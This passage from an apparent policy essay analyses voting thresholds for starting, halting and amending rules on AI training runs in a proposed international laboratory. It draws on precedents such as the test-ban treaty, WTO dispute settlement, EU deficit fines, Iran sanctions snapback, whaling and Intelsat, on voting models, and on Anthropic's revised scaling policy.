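|---|---|---|
| Approve an inspection | 30 | No inspection |
| Stop it after the inspectors' first report | 26 | It continues |
| Allow drilling | 26 | No drilling |
| Extend it beyond 60 days, by up to 70 days | 26 | It ends |
| Reject the inspectors' advice to end it | 34 | It ends |

Approving an inspection takes slightly fewer votes than other decisions of substance, which need two thirds of the Council, or 34 votes, according to the CTBTO's copy of the treaty. It is still much harder than securing a chemical weapons inspection, which needs no votes in favour.

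An inspection needs less support to continue than to start. The inspectors send their first report within 25 days of approval, and the Council then has 72 hours to stop the inspection. If all 51 members vote, an inspection with 26 to 29 supporters can continue but could not have started. (7, 5) produced the same kind of gap in the laboratory. The states on the two sides of the dispute are not allowed to vote. If both sit on the Council, the number of vote splits in the gap rises from four to six.

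Stopping an inspection and extending it each take 26 votes, so the default can decide the outcome when members are absent. Suppose that 22 members support an inspection, 20 oppose it and nine stay away. The opponents can't stop it after the first report, and the supporters can't extend it when the 60 days run out. If everyone had voted, one side would have had at least 26 votes and won both times.

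The last row of the table shows the inspectors' role. If they recommend ending an inspection at any time after the Council has let it continue, it ends unless 34 members object within 72 hours. At the first report, the inspection continues unless 26 members vote to end it. The inspectors' advice therefore reverses the default and raises the number of votes needed to overcome it from 26 to 34.

Nobody has tried these rules in a real dispute. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017, but there was no Council to approve an inspection. Requiring every important state to join can thus make a carefully chosen threshold irrelevant.

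### Trade rulings that one supporter can save

Under Article 16 of the World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement Understanding, members adopt an expert panel's report on a trade dispute within sixty days unless one side appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. Consensus here means that no member at the meeting formally objects. The winner will normally object, so the losing side has almost no chance of getting the report rejected. Article 17 applies the same rule to decisions on appeal, with a limit of thirty days.

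Under the GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, adopting a dispute report required consensus, so any member, including the loser, could block it. Since 1995, the WTO has adopted reports unless members agree by consensus to reject them, so one supporter is enough to secure adoption. Members have never rejected a report by consensus.

WTO members found another way to stop rulings, however. Members have to agree by consensus on appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals and needs three judges for each case. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017 because it objected to how the body interpreted its powers. By December 2019, too few judges were left to hear new appeals. Members cannot adopt a panel report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can keep the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing. Indonesia did this in December 2022 after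 losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but only among themselves.

WTO members thus lost the power to block reports directly but could still block them by refusing appointments. A laboratory could face the same problem if its treaty let a technical board halt runs but required all nine governments to agree on the board's members. A government that disliked halts could refuse every candidate until the board was too small to act. The treaty could prevent this by keeping members in office until their replacements arrive, or by letting someone else fill any vacancy the governments leave open for a month.

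### Deficit fines in the European Union

The European Union (EU) reversed the default for some penalties after its governments had been reluctant to punish each other. In November 2003 the Council of the EU, where member governments vote, suspended deficit proceedings against Germany and France, although the European Commission had recommended taking them further. After the euro crisis began, Regulation 1173/2011 made some penalties easier to impose on countries that use the euro. If the Commission recommends a deposit or a fine under the regulation's main procedure, it counts as adopted unless a qualified majority of the Council votes to reject it within ten days. The Council can also amend the recommendation by qualified majority.

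A qualified majority here means at least 55% of the participating countries, representing at least 65% of their combined population. The government facing the penalty cannot vote. Several governments whose countries hold 40% of that population could therefore keep a fine in place, whereas under the ordinary rule they would need many more partners to impose one.

By the time the EU revised its fiscal rules in 2024, this procedure had not led to a single fine for an excessive deficit. The closest case came in 2016. In July the Council found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which allowed fines of up to 0.2% of national income. The Commission then recommended a fine of zero for both countries, and the Council accepted this in August. (Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018 did pay fines for misreported statistics, but those required an ordinary vote by the governments.)

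The rule meant to make fines easier also protected the decision not to impose them. A government that wanted to punish Spain would have needed a qualified majority to change the Commission's recommendation. The default favours whoever writes the recommendation, whether the recommendation is strict or lenient. In the laboratory, a rule that adopts the technical board's advice unless seven members reject it would favour caution only if the board was cautious. If the board recommended continuing a run, three governments that agreed could keep it going.

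### The return of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. The governments that negotiated the deal thought Russia or China might veto new sanctions if Iran broke its promises, so UN Security Council Resolution 2231 reversed the usual default. If a participant in the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return without a vote unless the Council adopted a resolution within thirty days to keep them lifted. That resolution needed nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

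Under the resolution, a veto could be used to restore the old sanctions on Iran as well as to block new ones. France or Britain could report a breach and then veto any attempt to keep the sanctions lifted. This was possible because the whole Council had agreed to it in advance by unanimously adopting the resolution.

France, Germany and Britain reported a breach on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members voted in favour, nine against and two abstained, so the resolution would have failed even without a veto. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months for negotiations failed by the same count. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

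Iran, Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not properly completed its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the agreed limits and that they had begun that procedure in January 2020. The resolution would have expired on 18 October 2025 if the sanctions had not returned. On that day, Iran, Russia and China declared that all its provisions had ended, so the two sides disagreed about which UN sanctions were in force.

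The same resolution had produced a dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions although it had left the nuclear deal in 2018. It argued that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected, and the Council took no action.

Similar questions could arise in a laboratory governed by a treaty. The treaty might let any member order a safety review or a short pause, but the others could dispute whether a member keeps that right after secretly training a large model or giving notice to leave. The drafters should settle this in the treaty and give someone the authority to decide within a day whether an order to pause is valid.

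### Whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling sets the same threshold for allowing more whaling as for allowing less. Article III requires three quarters of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, for any change to the rules on catches. If a proposal fails, the existing rules remain.

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting in the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions. The 25 votes in favour were 78% of the votes cast and one more than the 24 required.

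The decision called for a full scientific assessment by 1990, after which the Commission would consider other limits. But the moratorium had no expiry date, so supporters of whaling needed three quarters of the votes to end it. In 2006 they won a vote, 33 to 32, on a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The declaration was a statement of opinion, so it needed only a simple majority and did not change the catch limits. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling lost by 27 votes to 41.

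The rule made it hard to ban whaling before 1982 and has made it hard to lift the moratorium since. Under (7, 7), a ban on large training runs could last for the same reason, but cautious governments would first have to win seven votes for it.

Governments that lose a vote can also leave or refuse to be bound. The whaling treaty lets a government exempt itself from a change by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan also objected, but withdrew its objection in the 1980s under American pressure. It left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

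### A threshold that fell after sixty days

The voting thresholds at Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which Forethought based its plan, depended on time rather than direction. Under the 1964 interim agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), members first tried to agree unanimously. If they couldn't, ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast. The United States held about 60% of the votes, so it could win these decisions alone.

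For fourteen matters, including budgets, large contracts and satellite launches, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member, the United States, by at least 12.5 percentage points. A proposal therefore needed about 73% of all votes, which required American support and some support from others. If members had not approved some of these proposals after sixty days, the margin dropped to 8.5 points and the total to about 69%. The lower margin applied only to choosing the satellite system and to particular budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites and the initial global network. The requirement stayed the same for the other matters, such as compensation for the American company that managed the system.

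Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the lower figure was chosen because Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5% of the votes. If those three supported the United States, the European members could delay a decision for sixty days but not block it permanently. However, new members could reduce every founder's share, and if they used the full allowance, the three countries would have been left with about 7%, too little to give the United States the votes it needed.

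Meetings also required attendance from members whose combined votes exceeded the American share by at least 8.5 points. The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but it couldn't hold one unless enough other members attended. Allies that together held more than about 31% of the votes could have prevented a meeting by staying away, even on matters where their votes couldn't change the result.

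There is little evidence that Intelsat's voting thresholds often decided the outcome, because Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. But members may have agreed more readily because they knew that resisting would delay a decision by only sixty days. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and had global coverage by 1969. Its permanent agreement, in force from 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40%.

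If an AI laboratory copied Intelsat's declining threshold, a run would become easier to start whenever cautious members used the full period for more tests. Suppose starting a run takes seven votes, or six after sixty days, and halting it takes three. Six supporters could then start a run after sixty days, and three opponents could vote to halt it. The laboratory could keep the useful part of Intelsat's rule by lowering thresholds over time only for decisions where delay increases the danger, such as approving a security repair.

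### Adapting these rules to a laboratory

The inspection rules are the easiest to copy. The nine members could let any government demand an independent inspection of a run, and require seven votes, three quarters of all members, to stop the inspection. If neither the government demanding the inspection nor the one hosting the data centre could vote, only seven governments would remain, so any one of them could let the inspection go ahead by not voting to stop it. An unnecessary inspection would take some staff time and might expose secrets, but the run could continue in the meantime. A mistaken halt would usually do more harm, which is a reason to require more support for a halt than for an inspection.

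The test-ban treaty offers a better model for halts. If the technical board recommended stopping a run, the halt could take effect at once and stand unless six of the nine members (two thirds) voted against it within 72 hours. Four governments could then keep a run stopped by abstaining or not attending. The AI treaty would still need to let three or more members halt a run when the board failed to act, since the EU's experience shows that officials may choose not to use their power to recommend penalties.

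The WTO, EU and Iran rules all enforce promises that governments had already made. A training run, however, can become dangerous without anyone breaking a promise. An agreed list of test results that automatically stop a run would make a halt more like these examples, but it would not cover dangers nobody had foreseen.

Organisations that build something together tend to have different voting rules. In its informal review of voting systems, Forethought describes ITER, an international fusion power project whose members include the EU, the United States, China, Russia and India. The EU has about 45% of the votes and the other members about 10% each, but many important decisions, including the budget, require unanimity. CERN generally decides by majority. Forethought also finds that international organisations usually apply their strictest voting rules to money, security and treaty changes.

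Halting an expensive AI run would involve both money and security, so governments accustomed to these organisations might expect it to require more votes rather than fewer. If spending ended without an approved budget, a unanimity rule for the budget could give each government a slow way to stop the work. But an alarmed government might have to wait months for the next budget vote, and a government with a different complaint could use the same veto to close the whole laboratory.

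## Changing the thresholds after capabilities shift

A treaty written for today's models will govern much stronger ones, so the members also need a rule for changing the thresholds. If a change takes too few votes, a small group of members can lower a start threshold of seven whenever they find it inconvenient. Requiring too many votes could leave the laboratory following rules written for systems it no longer uses.

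### Rules that survive their own amendment clause

*Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2004) describes a constitution as a pair of thresholds, (*s*, *S*). Ordinary proposals need *s* votes, and a change to *s* needs *S* votes. The constitution is self-stable if no other value of *s* could win *S* votes against the present one. The US Senate is roughly (60, 67), because ending debate on a bill takes 60 of the 100 senators and changing the Senate's rules takes 67.

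Barberà and Jackson argue that rules tend not to last unless they are self-stable, though they don't claim that self-stable rules are good. This is a problem for Buchanan and Tullock's advice to choose rules before anyone knows which side they will take. Members may agree on a threshold at that stage, but once they know more about their positions, they are likely to change it unless it is self-stable.

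In the model, each voter knows how likely it is to favour a future proposal and wants to be on the winning side. If all nine members of the laboratory were equally likely to favour a run, they would all prefer simple majority, whatever that likelihood was. They disagree about the threshold when their likelihoods differ. Suppose eight governments each favour 60% of runs and the ninth favours a third of them. Raising the threshold from six to seven matters only when exactly six members favour a run. The ninth then has a 60% chance of opposing it, so it wants the increase. Its best threshold is seven, while the other eight prefer five.

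Barberà and Jackson prove that every group has some self-stable pair of thresholds, one for ordinary decisions and one for amendments. But for many groups, no single threshold is self-stable if it governs both, and Barberà and Jackson call constitutions that rely on one "dangerously simplistic". Suppose five members want a threshold of four votes and the other four members want five. If the threshold is four, the four who want five have enough votes to raise it. If it is five, the other five can lower it. At any other threshold, all nine want a change. If amendments took six votes, a threshold of either four or five could last, because neither side has six members.

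The familiar combination of one half for ordinary business and two thirds for amendments can fail to be self-stable if two thirds of the voters would prefer a different threshold for ordinary business. Still, Barberà and Jackson find that simple majority is the natural choice for ordinary business in a self-stable constitution, provided amendments need a suitable supermajority.

### A rival's advance

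Suppose the nine members prefer start thresholds of 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 9, and the current threshold is seven. Each member likes a threshold less the further it is above or below that member's favourite. A move to six would get four votes and a move to eight would get three, so the threshold stays at seven even if a simple majority of five can change it.

Then a rival laboratory announces a much stronger model. As calculated earlier, a member prefers a threshold of seven if it considers an unwanted run three times as bad as a lost one. If the rival's progress makes a lost run three times as bad as before, the member considers the two equally bad and prefers five. If both members who wanted seven change their preference in this way, a move to six wins six votes, and only an amendment rule requiring seven or more votes prevents the change.

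| Votes needed to amend | Start thresholds that hold before the advance | Start thresholds that hold after it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 or 7 | 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 6 to 8 | 5 to 8 |
| 8 or 9 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 9 |

If a simple majority can change the start threshold, the threshold follows the median member's preference. A demanding amendment rule keeps almost any threshold in place, including one that the members chose badly.

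A separate reason to require at least seven votes for amendments is that the three cautious members' protection under (7, 3) depends on it. Barberà and Jackson point out that when one threshold governs everything, changing it in the middle of a dispute achieves nothing. If that threshold is seven, six supporters of a blocked run can't lower it, and seven don't need to. But if amendments took only six votes, the six could lower the start threshold and then start the run. They could also keep three opponents from stopping a run by raising the stop threshold to four.

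Until 2000, local school bonds and taxes in California needed two thirds of the vote, but a statewide ballot proposition could change that requirement by simple majority. Proposition 39 lowered it to 55% and passed with 53.4%, less than the new requirement. The laboratory's treaty should also require the amendment threshold for any change to that threshold, or a smaller group could lower it first and then amend the rest.

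Amendments should cover both thresholds together, because lowering only the start threshold would make the two overlap. The treaty could prevent this by defining the stop threshold as ten minus the start threshold.

### Whether the rule should hold

A rival's advance tells members something about the disadvantages of delay, but it isn't evidence that the next run is safe unless the rival's model has also revealed something about the dangers. The two members may also have changed their positions under pressure, perhaps from companies losing customers or from an ally that supplies their chips.

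It is impossible to tell from the vote count alone whether governments changed position because of new evidence or because of pressure, but it may help to look at which governments changed. Evidence that training is safer should make most governments less cautious, though by different amounts, while pressure on two governments moves only those two. In the example, three members still prefer thresholds of eight or nine. If amendments take seven votes, the six who want a lower threshold have to persuade one of those three. This is a rough test, because a cautious government can ignore good evidence, and a government without AI companies may have little to lose from delay.

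If the rival is a cautious laboratory, it may respond by lowering its own threshold. Both would then take more risk, and neither would gain a lead. The members could instead lower the threshold for six months. It would then return to seven unless seven members renewed the reduction. That would suit members who think the danger from the rival is temporary.

A high amendment threshold also blocks changes in the cautious direction. Suppose that, instead of a rival's advance, an accident leads three of the members who had preferred six or seven to prefer eight. A move to eight would have six supporters and fail. To avoid this, the treaty could let five members raise the start threshold but require seven to lower it. The threshold would then rise easily after a scare and might not come back down. If the three members later returned to their old views, a move from eight back to seven would have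 only six votes. Letting increases expire would solve this, but an increase might expire while the danger remains.

### Obeying a rule without a court

Barberà and Jackson assume that voters obey whatever rule is in force. But a state that loses a vote can ignore the result or leave, and usually no court can force it to comply. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask which voting rules can work under these conditions.

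In the 2003 version of the paper, governments repeatedly vote on joint actions that succeed only if everyone takes part. A halt fits this description fairly well, since one government that continues training can undo the benefit for all. A member that favours an action gains from it, and one that opposes it loses by taking part. If an outvoted member refuses, it avoids that loss, but the others stop cooperating. It therefore complies only if

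loss from complying ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × *U*.

*U* is the average benefit of membership per vote, and *δ* is how much a government values the next vote relative to this one. *δ* is higher when governments are patient, when they expect to stay in office, and when the organisation votes often.

Suppose a halt benefits each supporter by 1 unit and harms each opponent by 1.5, and each of the nine members is independently equally likely to support or oppose it. If someone could enforce the result, the best threshold would be six. But *U* is only 0.073, so without enforcement members comply only if *δ* is at least 0.95. That means valuing next year at no less than a little over half of this year if votes are monthly, or 95% of this year if they are annual.

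If governments are less patient than this, raising the threshold to seven or eight does not help, because an outvoted member would lose just as much by complying. Only unanimity works, because no member ever has to act against its interests. The best rule in the model is therefore either unanimity or the rule that would be best with enforcement.

Maggi and Morelli, like Mueller, reject thresholds of half or less because of the risk of repeated reversals, which (7, 3) avoids. A stop threshold of three can be easier to sustain than one of six. If a member gains 2.5 when an unwanted run is halted and loses 1 when a wanted one is, three is the best threshold. Members then comply as long as *δ* is at least 0.56, because each expects the rule to help it often enough to make an occasional defeat acceptable.

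Member 9 does not expect that. It opposes nearly every halt, so it will obey only if the laboratory offers it something else, such as chips, revenue or access to the models. If it loses 1 unit from each halt, halts occur in one month out of ten, and *δ* is 0.9 per month, then membership must provide about 0.21 units a month in other benefits. If a rival's advance makes the loss from each halt five times as large, the required benefit rises to about 1.06 units a month.

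A government's patience, *δ*, may also fall sharply when compliance matters most, because *δ* includes the chance that cooperation will continue. A government that expects one training run to give it a decisive lead may see little future cooperation to lose.

For middling values of *δ*, the model's best arrangement is majority rule for technical matters and unanimity for sensitive ones. Maggi and Morelli use this to explain why the EU requires unanimity on foreign policy and the admission of new members. If the laboratory followed the same arrangement, the halts with the highest stakes would need everyone's consent, which conflicts with the case for making such halts easy. The members could reduce this conflict by jointly controlling the data centres and encryption keys, so that an outvoted government could not easily continue alone.

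Side payments make majority rule easier to sustain, but they also have to be self-enforcing, and a government that favours a halt might vote against it to collect compensation. Majority rule is also easier to sustain when members usually agree, because cooperation is worth more to them and they have more to lose by defecting.

In the model, organisations may move from unanimity to majority rule as they grow, as the EU has in several areas, but they never move back. This result assumes that the costs of acting and the members' patience stay the same. If a jump in AI capability raised the stakes or made governments less patient, a laboratory that began with majority rule could lose the ability to enforce it.

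In Maggi and Morelli's model, governments are alike when they choose the voting rule. In *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, Caro-Burnett lets them differ and finds that, for a wide range of *δ*, the best arrangement gives voting power to only some countries. The 2020 working paper shows that such arrangements amount to voting weights and sometimes resemble the distribution of power in the United Nations. Equal votes may therefore be hard to sustain in a laboratory whose members differ as much as the leading AI powers do from everyone else.

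### Amending Forethought's treaty

Forethought's draft treats an amendment as a major decision, which takes two thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any amendment, including one that gave the other founders power over halts. The present rule on halts benefits the United States, so it would be stable.

The two-thirds rule for major decisions is less secure, because any coalition with enough votes to approve a deployment could also lower the threshold for future deployments. The United States might at first hold two thirds of the counted votes, in which case it could abolish the rule by itself unless the treaty also required the founders' consent. The note's summary includes that requirement.

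Some changes would not need an amendment. Under the draft, the project may change the limit of 10^27 operations on outside training as algorithms improve. Changing the limit is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could probably raise or lower it alone.

The treaty would be an interim arrangement. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide whether AGI had arrived, so whoever chose the experts could influence the deadline. The draft does not specify what happens if the deadline passes without agreement. If the interim rules stayed in force, the United States would have little reason to agree quickly to a permanent treaty.

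Intelsat, which Forethought uses as a model, replaced its interim rules. Forethought describes the promise to renegotiate as a concession the United States made to get a quick agreement on favourable terms. The 1964 agreement required the United States to convene a conference, which opened in 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, and the delegates agreed on a text in 1971. By 1973 the United States had accepted a much smaller share of the votes, and the American company that managed the system was due to hand over that role.

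The United States still needed its partners, because foreign countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. It might need them much less after AGI. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, it would then lose little future cooperation by refusing a fair permanent agreement. The other founders would have more leverage before AGI, while the project still depended on their chip industries and researchers, but nobody would yet know what the permanent rules would need to deal with.

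### How Anthropic changed its own rule

Competition has already led one AI company to revise a commitment to pause, though no states voted on it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

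Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. To support the third reason, it cited a RAND report's conclusion that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the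 intended spirit of the policy.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The new version also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

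Critics can reply that competition was the most predictable pressure on a pledge to pause, and that a company can't bind itself with a promise it may withdraw before keeping it starts to hurt the business. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and it warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But Anthropic says the policy led it to build stronger safeguards, such as filters against help with biological weapons. Dropping the pledge also did not rule out pauses, since the six-week training delay described earlier came afterwards.

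In Barberà and Jackson's terms, Anthropic needed only its own consent to amend the rule. It issued four more versions between April and July 2026. An amendment threshold of seven out of nine members would make a laboratory's rule harder to change, but it would not help if all nine feared the same rival and changed their minds together.

The members could write the treaty from the beginning so that the start threshold depends on competitors' progress. Starting work might normally require seven votes, but six if an outside developer had trained a model above a stated level of capability. The members could then respond to a rival's progress without amending the treaty.

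Anthropic's experience shows how hard it would be to judge whether such a condition had been met. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. The nine members would know even less about a rival's model than Anthropic knew about its own, and those who wanted the lower threshold would have a reason to overstate the rival's progress.
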